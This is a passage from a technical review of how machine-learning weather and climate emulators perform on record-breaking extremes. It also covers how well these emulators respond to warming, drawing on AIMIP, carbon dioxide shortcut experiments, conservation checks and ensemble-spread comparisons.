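A test on hot days alone makes the second forecast look perfect, although it gives a false alarm on nine days out of ten.

Zhang and colleagues chose their records by what had happened, so they needed to show that the physics-based model was not winning in this way. They used three checks:

- They reported errors on all days as well. The physics-based model's errors there were similar in size to the others', so it was not gaining on records by exaggerating everywhere.
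- They calculated *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model had forecast. They then raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts and recalculated both. A model that was merely a little too cool would catch up once its forecasts were raised, but GraphCast still had lower precision for the same recall.
- They chose cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both the physics-based model and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. The physics-based model was again more accurate.

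The last check avoids the dilemma, but it covers only one learned model and leaves out every record GraphCast failed to forecast. The precision and recall results are stronger evidence because they include both false alarms and missed records.

### Do probabilistic models reverse the result?

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas a single physics-based run simulates one of them. The average will rarely exceed a record, even if the model has learned the probabilities correctly.

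Smoothing probably explains part of the shortage of records in the learned forecasts, but it explains their larger errors less well. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40°C, and it reaches 40°C. A forecast of the average, 38°C, misses by 2°C. A single run that picks one of the three values at random misses by 0, 2 or 4°C, for a root-mean-square error of 2.6°C. The physics-based run had smaller errors than the learned forecasts on record days, so it must have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid. Smoothing also matters least in the first few days, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap then. Some of the older models' weakness was therefore probably real.

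Wessel and colleagues tested ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. They compared operational versions of GenCast and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble statistically, as many weather services do. Their main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score covers every day, so it penalises false alarms.

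| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | (reference) | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

The simple correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's missed records to about the learned models' level. Many of its original misses therefore occurred because the ensemble was too cool and its spread too narrow. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score remained worse than the learned models'.

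The results depended on the reference data. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records by the team's definition and ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models were clearly ahead when scored against the operational analyses, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. When scored against ERA5, the ranking varied with the measure and the time of day.

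Wessel and colleagues therefore also used 5,778 weather stations. At these stations, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. This is good evidence that the two models forecast record heat better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble in 2022. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one, so preparing only for the forecast range would often have been inadequate with either kind of model.

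### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Comparing forecasts can show that a model fails on record-breaking events, but not whether it fails because its training data lacked similar events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. They created one artificially by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model.

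They trained the model on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

- the full record;
- the record without any sample in which tropical sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale;
- a record of the same reduced size, but with other samples removed at random;
- the record without such storms in the western Pacific only;
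- the record without such storms in the North Atlantic only.

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting values, for a total of 25 models, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The randomly reduced version served as a control. If it did as well as the full version, the amount of training data could not explain any failure.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the result. Almost all forecasts from the full and randomly reduced versions predicted pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly the threshold for Category 5 in ERA5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. Across all 20 test storms, that version barely went below 980, and when the team started it from an already intense storm, it weakened the storm. Emergency planners using it would have received a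 forecast of a moderate hurricane, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Yet the versions had similar scores for global weather, and the one trained without strong cyclones forecast storm tracks about as well as the full version. A reviewer who checked only those results would have missed a potentially deadly fault.

The reduced training data still contained many storms below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, but these did not help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong ones from another ocean, still forecast intensification in the western Pacific and matched the full version on three of the 13 storms tested. FourCastNet could therefore apply what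 it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to strong ones.

The experiment used a single early model because retraining takes a lot of compute. The team expects similar models to behave the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on FGN or GenCast.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. ERA5 shows a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours when rainfall is averaged over a box 100 kilometres across. The highest earlier value for that box in the machine-learning models' training data was 33 mm.

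In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined the forecasts. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm, and eight days ahead GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm. FuXi got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, rising to 44 mm one day ahead. Rarity alone cannot explain FuXi's low five-day forecast, since the event was equally rare at both lead times. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the error to blurring.

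GraphCast's training data contained similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the northern hemisphere, so its successful forecast for Dubai need not have been extrapolation. The team calls learning from such storms *translocation*. To test the idea, they reduced the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area to at most 30 mm in 12 hours and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

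This supports translocation, but the test is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain removes examples of heavy rain, but it also teaches the model that such storms never produce more than 30 mm. That could have reduced the forecast for Dubai even if GraphCast had originally learned to make it another way.

The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced the work in October 2026 under the title *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The title is true of Dubai's rain, which was unprecedented locally but not globally, but it would be risky to rely on it for the world's strongest storms. The team picked five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. One or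 two similar storms in the training data may not be enough, particularly if the model also blurs its forecasts.

The study measured success against ERA5's rainfall rather than rain-gauge measurements, and did not compare the learned models with a physics-based one. ECMWF reported that its own physics-based model had also forecast the event quite accurately. The Dubai case is therefore evidence that learned models can predict a local record, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

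### Newer models place cyclones well but make them too weak

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the insurer AXA, compared recent machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used versions of GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms in 2025, they used FGN and a version of GenCast, both fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses.

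Chalumeau and colleagues turned the storm positions predicted by all ensemble members into a map of probability density and measured the density where the storm really was. Earlier evaluations often averaged the predicted positions and measured the distance from that average to the real storm, which can be misleading. If half the members predict that a typhoon will move north and half predict that it will move west, the average lies between the two paths, where no member predicts a storm.

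They could score 41 of the 2025 storms. FGN gave a higher density at the observed position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of them, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's density there was typically about two and a half times the ensemble's. In the earlier group, GenCast gave the higher density for 68% of the 106 storms scored, and FourCastNet 3 for 58%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure better.

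Forecasts of wind strength did not show a comparable improvement. FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the average bias of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. Fine-tuning on the operational analyses, which have stronger storms than ERA5, did not eliminate the underestimation. The learned ensembles were also too narrow, so the true wind fell outside their range too often. The storms looked realistic in other respects. Low pressure was linked to strong wind almost as closely as in the analyses, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 for the analyses.

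The team selected storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test cannot measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms. An authority would want to know this before ordering evacuations. The location score also ignores ensemble members that contain no matching storm. In 2025, 21% of FGN's members and 34% of the physics-based ensemble's had no match, so leaving them out did not create FGN's lead.

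In TCBench, a public cyclone benchmark by Gomez and colleagues, the US weather service's physics-based ensemble forecast cyclone tracks one to five days ahead better than the learned ensembles tested. This does not necessarily contradict the ranking that favors learned ensembles, because TCBench uses different models, seasons and scores.

### What the studies show together

| Study | Learned models | Events | Main result |
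|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, single forecasts | Heat, cold and wind records, 2018 and 2020 | Physics-based forecast better |
| Wessel and colleagues | GenCast and FGN, ensembles | Heat records, 2022 | Learned ensembles better, except in some tests against ERA5 |
| Sun and colleagues, cyclone experiment | FourCastNet, retrained | 20 Category 5 cyclones | No extrapolation from weaker storms, some transfer between oceans |
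| Sun and colleagues, Dubai study | GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi | Mainly one rainstorm | Two models forecast the local record well |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, ensembles | 178 tropical cyclones | Better locations, but peak winds too weak |

The first two studies differ in their models, test years, type of forecast and reference data, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. For record heat, the evidence now favours the newer ensembles. There is no comparable global test of them on record rainfall or wind, and they might not pass one, because the cyclone winds they forecast are too weak.

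Learned models generally predict where and when an event will happen better than how strong it will be, and Messori and colleagues found the same pattern across their review. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the timing and position of a severe cold front over the US High Plains in December 2022 better than operational physics-based models did, but they were no better at predicting its extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied that front suspect that the learned models simply moved it at the typical speed of fronts in the training data, which happened to suit this case. If so, the models would not time an unusually slow front as well.

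The two experiments by Sun and colleagues also suggest checking whether the training data contain similar events of the same strength anywhere in the world, which no score shows. If the data do, the model may be able to forecast a local record. If they don't, the only direct evidence comes from FourCastNet, which failed in that case.

### Writing an extreme-event test

The river authority's purpose statement covers storms that bring more than 80 mm of rain to the upper catchment in three days. An emulator that passes a test on those storms might still fail on a storm that brings twice as much. A reviewer could add a second test for storms above the highest three-day total that the catchment's gauges measured in the emulator's training years, say 130 mm, and set that threshold before anyone runs the forecasts.

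The held-out years may contain only one or two such storms. The reviewer can enlarge the sample by adding catchments that get the same kind of winter storm, each with its own threshold. A storm that floods several catchments counts only once. If the emulator catches all six storms in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all 60 in a larger sample, the upper limit is about 5%.

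The emulator and the physics-based model should supply ensembles that start from the same analysis and receive the same statistical correction. The reviewer then scores the forecasts for every day from October to March against the gauges, including days without storms, and reports the Brier score, the number of false alarms and the share of storms that exceeded every ensemble member. Plotting the forecast error against how far each storm exceeded 130 mm would show whether the forecasts level off near the old record.

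For the reservoir, missed floods should count more than false alarms because they cost ten times as much. One study in the Messori review found that which model is more valuable can depend on this balance of costs. For temperature and wind extremes, ECMWF's physics-based forecast tended to be more valuable when protection was cheap compared with the loss, and AIFS when protection was expensive.

The developers should also list the heaviest storms of the same type in the training data, wherever they occurred. If none brought more than 130 mm over a similar area, they could retrain a smaller version of the emulator without the heaviest storms and see whether it still predicts them. If they cannot do this, they should write in the purpose statement that the emulator is untested above 130 mm and name the forecast that duty hydrologists will use instead.

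Other uses need different measures. A coastal authority that only needs to choose which towns to evacuate could judge a cyclone model mainly on location and false alarms, and might accept winds that are somewhat too weak. A port deciding whether its cranes can withstand the storm should test predicted peak winds against measurements at the quay, and reject a model that underestimates them by 20%, even if it locates every cyclone perfectly.

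## Testing whether climate emulators respond to warming for the right reasons

The river authority's planners want to know how heavy the worst daily rainfall will be in the 2060s. They cannot check the answer in advance, so they need evidence that an emulator's climate changes by the right amount when the sea warms and carbon dioxide rises. In 2026 several groups tested this by altering the inputs of learned climate models. Some models that had reproduced past climate very well produced physically implausible results.

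### Why matching the past is weak evidence

ERA5 already contains the combined effects of rising carbon dioxide, other pollutants, ozone loss and a warming ocean. An emulator trained on ERA5 has therefore seen the trends that it has to reproduce in a test against ERA5. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, describe three ways for a model to get a past trend right without having learned its cause:

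- If carbon dioxide is one of its inputs, the model can use it as a *shortcut*, an input that goes along with the right answer in the training data without being the main cause.
- If carbon dioxide is not an input, the model can credit the gas's effects to sea temperature, which rose at the same time.
- The model can reproduce the training record itself instead of responding to its inputs.

A small invented example shows why a good match cannot rule out the shortcut. Suppose that over the training years the sea warmed by 0.5°C, carbon dioxide rose by 60 parts per million and the land warmed by 1°C. A simple model estimates land warming L from sea warming S and the rise in carbon dioxide C:

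L = a·S + b·C

| Model | a | b | Land warming in the record (°C) | Land warming if carbon dioxide stays fixed (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sea only | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uses carbon dioxide only | 0 | 1/60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uses both | 1 | 1/120 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All three models fit the record perfectly. Testing them on held-out years cannot distinguish them as long as the sea and carbon dioxide keep rising in the same proportion. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes one without the other.

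A model can also miss a trend that is in its training data. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. Most emulators learn from steps of a few hours, and the period contains about 50,000 six-hour steps, so the trend amounts to about 0.00002°C per step. The weather often changes the temperature by several degrees in six hours, so a model could miss the trend entirely with almost no effect on its training loss. Beucler and colleagues report that the version of ACE2 with the lowest short-range loss was not necessarily the one with the best climate. ACE2's developers ran eight five-year simulations after each round of training to see the difference.

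### AIMIP Phase 1

The most systematic comparison so far is the AI Model Intercomparison Project, or AIMIP. It copies a project set up in 1989 for physics-based models, in which every model receives the same observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice and simulates the atmosphere above them. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. The developers trained them on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and ran each one five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, which left 2015–2024 as a test period. The training data for DLESyM, a learned model from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, overlapped this period because it ran to mid-2016. The organisers also requested runs with the whole sea surface 2°C or 4°C warmer.

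Henn and colleagues did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises almost every year, so a model can use it to identify the date. The model could then learn when individual events such as major El Niños happened instead of learning what caused the weather that came with them. Excluding carbon dioxide removes the most obvious indicator of the date, but it does not fully solve the problem because the average sea temperature also trends upward. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still learn effects of carbon dioxide that correlate with the warming sea, whether or not the sea caused them.

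The learned models generally simulated past climate better than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model in the comparison. Most had smaller errors in average climate and slightly smaller errors in the atmosphere's response to El Niño. This comparison favours them, because they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not been tuned to it. However, most of the learned models understated the day-to-day variability of most quantities, typically by 2–10%, and most were too cool in the test period. Even in the training period, most underestimated the trends to some degree.

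The warmer-sea runs separated the models much more clearly.

| Model | Warmth of 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Captured fairly well | Air over the sea warms as much as the sea, and land warms more |
| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Similar |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | General warming, with no extra warming over land |
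| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

It is implausible for land to cool when the whole ocean warms by 4°C, because a warmer sea heats and moistens the air that blows over the land, and the extra moisture sends more heat radiation down to the ground. In GFDL-CM4 and earlier physics-based studies, land warms more than the sea. The three models that cooled the land had also underestimated recent warming, so the ten-year test period gave some sign of the problem. The ArchesWeather models tracked recent warming but lacked the extra warming over land when the ocean warmed by 4°C, a flaw the test period did not reveal.

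Some of the land warming behind DLESyM's good result could have come from how its input files were prepared. Sea-surface temperature has no value over land, so developers must fill the gaps. DLESyM's developers interpolated between the nearest seas, and in the warmer-sea runs they added the extra degrees to the filled values too. The model's land points therefore received warmer inputs directly, although a map of land and sea encourages it to ignore the filled values. Filling methods do not explain all of the differences between models, because NeuralGCM and ACE2.1-ERA5 both merge sea temperatures with their own land values and gave opposite results. A reviewer should still ask exactly what the experimenters changed in the input files.

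### Trends that the inputs cannot explain

Baxter and colleagues examined the AIMIP models' trends for 1981–2014 in more detail and compared them with a larger group of physics-based models. Over the 34 years, land temperature changed by −0.28 to 1.18°C in the middle 90% of the learned models' simulations, compared with 0.63 to 1.06°C in the middle 90% of the physics-based ones. Without MD-1.5, which cooled slightly, the learned models' range was still 0.26 to 1.24°C. For temperature and humidity trends, the learned models differed from one another two to six times as much as the physics-based models did. They had all learned from the same dataset, so the differences came from how their developers had designed and trained them.

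Closeness to ERA5's 0.96°C may not be the right basis for ranking the models. The physics-based models in the main comparison received the observed rise in carbon dioxide and other pollutants as well as observed sea conditions. When modellers kept the sea conditions but held carbon dioxide and the other pollutants at pre-industrial levels, average land warming dropped from 0.90 to 0.60°C. AIMIP models also receive only data on the sea, sea ice and sunlight. If the physics-based models are right about the causes, an AIMIP model that produces 0.96°C is warming the land too much for its inputs, probably because its response to the sea includes some of carbon dioxide's direct effect. It could then exaggerate the land's response to a warmer sea in a future with a different mix of pollutants.

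Temperatures in the stratosphere, the layer above roughly 10 to 15 kilometres, are clearer evidence of this. Carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere in recent decades. Most of the AIMIP models also simulated cooling there, although neither carbon dioxide nor ozone was among their inputs. ACE2.1-ERA5 simulated almost no stratospheric temperature trend, which is closer to what its inputs should produce. On this trend, it would still have scored worse against ERA5 than the models that simulated cooling.

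NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 reproduced part of the record of a wind cycle that it had no mechanism to generate. High above the equator, the wind switches between easterly and westerly roughly every two years. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, without forcing from sea temperatures. cBottle's wind had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5's from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The model generates each map of the atmosphere from the sea temperatures and the date, without using the previous state, so it cannot carry the cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had been using the pattern of sea temperatures to retrieve stratospheric conditions from the training years.

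The same model's year-to-year changes in land temperature followed ERA5 better after 2014 (a correlation of 0.87) than before (0.78), because the sea largely determines them, but its average land temperature was 0.85°C too low. A reviewer should therefore compare the training and test periods separately for each quantity that matters, and look most closely at quantities that depend only weakly on the inputs.

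### Changing one input at a time

The AIMIP rules prevent a direct test of the carbon dioxide shortcut, so Baxter and colleagues ran one on ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of ACE2 that does receive carbon dioxide. Reviewers can use the same procedure for other inputs:

1. **Run the model normally.** The team made 37 simulations with the observed sea, sea ice and carbon dioxide, starting at ten-day intervals through 1980. ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the land warming well.
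2. **Change a single input.** They repeated all 37 simulations with carbon dioxide held at its average over the training years. This value was well within the range the model had seen, so an unfamiliar concentration could not explain a strange result.
3. **Work out what physics predicts.** Most of the land warming should remain, because the sea still warms. The stratosphere should largely stop cooling. Physics-based runs with fixed outside influences put numbers on these expectations.
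4. **Compare the change, not just the final climate.** Subtracting one set of runs from the other shows how much of each trend the model produces through that input.

| Trend, 1981–2014 | Physics-based models with outside influences fixed | ACE2-ERA5 with carbon dioxide fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Land warming | About two-thirds remains | Disappears |
| Warming of the tropical upper air | Remains, at a similar size | Almost disappears |
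| A pattern of summer wind changes over the North Atlantic and Europe | 31% remains | 31% remains |

Land warming in ACE2-ERA5 thus came almost entirely through carbon dioxide, whereas in the physics-based models most of it came through the sea. The two kinds of model agreed on the European winds, so the shortcut does not affect every quantity. The comparison is inexact because the physics-based runs also fixed ozone and airborne particles. But that makes the land result more striking, since ACE2-ERA5 lost more warming even though the team removed fewer causes.

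Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* that ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM reproduced warming in the tropical upper air better than physics-based models. They suggested that the two models had learned the effects of tropical storm clouds from short-term weather. That explanation now looks doubtful for ACE2-ERA5, because most of its warming trend vanished when the experiment held carbon dioxide fixed. NeuralGCM does not take carbon dioxide as an input, so its result cannot come from using carbon dioxide as a shortcut.

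Other versions of ACE2 share the fault. When McGibbon and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level in ACE2.5-ERA5 but left ocean conditions unchanged, the global warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. The stratosphere correctly stopped cooling. The emulator had therefore learned carbon dioxide's real effect on the stratosphere, but also a false effect on the warming trend that a reviewer who checked only the stratosphere would have missed.

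Researchers can check an emulator trained on ERA5 only against an approximate answer from physics. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) points out that nobody has observed an atmosphere with the real sea temperatures of 1940–2020 and constant carbon dioxide. If an emulator instead imitates a physics-based model, its developers can run the original model under the new conditions and compare the results. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, made this comparison for ACE2-SHiELD, a version of ACE2 that imitates the US model SHiELD. With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the emulator warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, much less than SHiELD did.

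### Repairing the response

Removing carbon dioxide from a model's inputs does not necessarily make it use the sea properly. ACE2-ERA5, which had carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the warming trend, but ACE2.1-ERA5, its AIMIP version without that input, mostly missed it. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a related model from relying on any single input. At each training step, they hid up to 20 of its 44 inputs, chosen at random, and trained it to predict everything from the rest. This reduced the shortfall in the model's warming trend over the 2015–2024 test period from 0.28°C to 0.18°C per decade. If it continued, the remaining error would still add up to 0.9°C over 50 years. The model trained with hidden inputs also drifted further from ERA5 in total water vapour during the test period.

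Clark and colleagues changed the training data instead. They ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD in which the sea warmed steadily by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days:

X = 2ⁿ · X₀

Here X₀ is a central concentration (the level in 1997, or two or four times that) and n is a random number between −2 and 2, so each level lay between a quarter of the central value and four times it. In these data, a high concentration no longer implies a warm sea, so the shortcut does not work. The team mixed these data with ordinary simulations and trained a new emulator on 90 simulated years, fewer than either of its two predecessors had needed.

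With the sea 4°C warmer, the new emulator's map of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22°C, and its changes in very heavy daily rainfall also agreed closely with SHiELD's. A version trained without the random-carbon-dioxide simulations did reasonably well near the surface when carbon dioxide stayed fixed at its 1979 level, but made much larger errors with the warmer sea. Testing a model with a mild change to an input is therefore not enough to show that it can handle a large one.

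This method depends on simulations, since no one can vary the real atmosphere's carbon dioxide at random. The emulator also inherits SHiELD's errors, and its inputs leave out other influences such as airborne particles. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* proposes retraining on ERA5 alone, with a method called ReRoute. ReRoute preserved much more of the warming in ACE2-ERA5 when carbon dioxide stayed fixed. This is an improvement, but a reviewer should not treat the smallest possible loss of warming as the goal, because the physics-based models also lose about a third of the land warming.

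### Conservation and relationships between variables

Some checks do not need a reference simulation, because physics limits what any correct model can do. Ullrich and colleagues suggest starting with basic ones. The total mass of air should stay constant, no grid cell should contain a negative amount of water vapour, and air near the ground should not hold more vapour than it can before condensing. Over the whole globe, water must also balance:

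change in water vapour = evaporation − precipitation

*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) shows how this budget can expose a bad response. When researchers raised carbon dioxide in a standard version of ACE, rainfall increased while evaporation fell, leaving too little moisture to supply the rain. In the physics-based model that the emulator imitates, rainfall decreased. The researchers suspect that the emulator had learned to associate warmth with rain because the tropics are both warmer and rainier than the rest of the world, and so it added rain when the extra carbon dioxide warmed the air. They then changed the network's design but kept the same training data.

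Many developers now force their models to obey conservation laws, which balances the budgets but can hide the error being corrected. ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean, has a correction that closes the global water budget at every step. When its developers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulator added water vapour to the air far too quickly. Evaporation rose only modestly, so the correction balanced the budget by cutting rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. Clark and colleagues trained their emulator with and without forced energy conservation, and found that forcing it made little difference once the training data included random carbon dioxide levels. Reviewers should therefore ask for the size of each correction as well as the balanced total, because a correction that grows sharply under a new input is a sign that the underlying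 model has failed.

Known relationships between quantities give tighter limits. Atmospheric water vapour increases by about 7% per degree of warming, but global rainfall increases by only 1–2%. For 4°C of warming, that means about 31% more vapour and 4–8% more rain. An emulator that increased global rainfall by 30% would be wrongly raising rainfall at about the same rate as vapour, though an increase of that size could easily look plausible in a single catchment. The rainfall figures are for warming caused by carbon dioxide, which also slightly suppresses rainfall, so rainfall can increase somewhat faster in a run that warms only the sea.

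Such checks can also show that a model reproduces a trend without its expected cause. In the southern summer, the jet stream has moved towards the pole, and in physics-based models this shift occurs alongside a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the Antarctic at a height of about 10 kilometres. Most AIMIP models showed both changes, but in ArchesWeatherGen and ACE2.1-ERA5 the jet moved without an increase in the contrast. This would be a reason not to use those two models to study why the jet moves, though it doesn't prove their jets are wrong, since warming in the subtropics alone may be able to move the jet.

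### Idealised tests

An *idealised test* replaces the real atmosphere with a simplified one for which scientists know roughly what should happen. In one standard case, the atmosphere starts with smooth bands of wind and temperature and a small disturbance, which should grow into a train of weather systems. Ullrich and colleagues ran this test on a learned weather model called SFNO. The weather systems appeared, but so did the outlines of mountains and continents, which were not in the starting state. The network had learned the Earth's geography from its training data, and users could not remove it. An emulator like this may work for the present Earth but be useless for studying how mountains affect the climate.

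They also propose that reviewers test cause and effect by disturbing the air at a single grid point and measuring how far the effect spreads in one step. A pressure disturbance cannot travel faster than sound, which covers about 7,300 kilometres in six hours. If a change over Ireland alters the air over New Zealand in one six-hour step, the model has linked the two places by correlation. Physics-based models rarely need this test because their equations pass information only between nearby points, but a network that processes the whole globe at once has no such limit.

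According to Ullrich and colleagues, Pangu-Weather passed four idealised tests, including one in which a storm develops over the Pacific. Researchers concluded that the model probably encodes some physics. But its forecasts blurred badly in Bonavita's study and fell short on record-breaking weather, so passing these tests does not show that a model is accurate enough for a particular job.

Suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide is an especially useful test for climate emulators because it checks the speed of the response as well as its size. The stratosphere took about 60 days to cool by 7 or 8°C in SHiELD, but less than 15 days in ACE2-SOM. ACE2-SOM's lower atmosphere also reached its final, much warmer state in about 90 days, when the ocean beneath had barely begun to warm. ACE2-SOM was trained only on climates that had already settled, so it could reproduce those climates but not the transition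 between them.

Very long runs test whether an emulator stays stable, which matters to anyone planning long simulations. Clark and colleagues ran their new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates, with the same inputs every year. It was stable in three, but in year 506 of the fourth, moisture in the stratosphere began to collapse, and the simulated world then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years for no physical reason. ACE2.5-ERA5 has completed 1,000-year runs without drifting but failed the fixed-carbon-dioxide test, so a stable emulator can still respond wrongly to warming.

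### Whether the spread of an ensemble measures uncertainty

Planners often use the range of results from several models to judge how wrong the projections might be. In November 2026, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues tested this approach with five AIMIP models and five physics-based ones in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*. They separated the differences between the models' averages from the differences between repeated runs of the same model, which represent natural fluctuations.

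| Variance of monthly land temperature (°C²) | Physics-based models | Learned models | Learned models, sea 2°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between runs of the same model | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Between models | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The learned models varied less in both respects, which affects their estimates of extremes. Averaged over the world's land, the temperature threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than 1°C lower in the learned models than in the physics-based ones. A health service that relied on the learned models would therefore prepare for milder heat.

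To test whether the ranges were the right width, the team also compared both groups with ERA5, using a method similar to a rank histogram. For temperature, the learned models' range was too narrow, with ERA5 falling too often at its edges, and the physics-based models' range was too wide, with ERA5 falling too often in the middle. The physics-based models' error was larger across the quantities tested. The learned models had an advantage here too, because they had trained on the ERA5 values used for the comparison.

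Baxter and colleagues found instead that the learned models disagreed more than the physics-based ones, but they compared 34-year trends, which the training loss hardly constrains. Landsberg and colleagues compared monthly temperatures, which vary mostly with the seasons, and the learned models agree about the seasons because they all learned them from ERA5. The Landsberg comparison also left out cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, whose land cooled slightly.

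When the sea was 2°C warmer, the variance between the learned models roughly doubled. This estimate is uncertain, because leaving out one model can lower the ratio to 0.78, so a single model may account for much of the increase. Even so, planners should not assume that the narrow range from the past will hold in a warmer climate. Close agreement under warming would not be strong evidence that the models were right either, because models with the same training data can share the same mistake.

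### When the physics-based models are wrong too

Nobody has observed a warmer world, so every test of how emulators behave in one depends at some point on physics-based models or theory. Physics-based models have serious errors too. They overestimate the past warming of the tropical upper air by almost a factor of two. Rucker and colleagues found that neither physics-based nor learned models reproduced the observed drying of arid regions, although the learned models generally came closer. Both kinds also made the European wind changes much too weak. In the comparison by Landsberg and colleagues, one physics-based model was on average 2.8°C too warm near the surface, whereas the learned models' average errors in the training period were all below 0.5°C.

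ERA5 is also an imperfect reference. It shows the air above the tropical oceans drying until the 1990s, but other reanalyses do not confirm this trend, and it may be an artefact of changing observations. None of the learned models fully reproduced the drying, and it would be unwise to count that against them.

Ullrich and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a learned model is at fault whenever it disagrees with a physics-based one. A disagreement should count more when scientists understand the quantity well. Theory, observations and physics-based models all show that land warms faster than the sea, so an emulator that cools the land when the ocean warms has failed. But if an emulator warms the tropical upper air less than GFDL-CM4 does, the emulator may be more accurate, and the reviewer needs to find out why the two differ before judging it.

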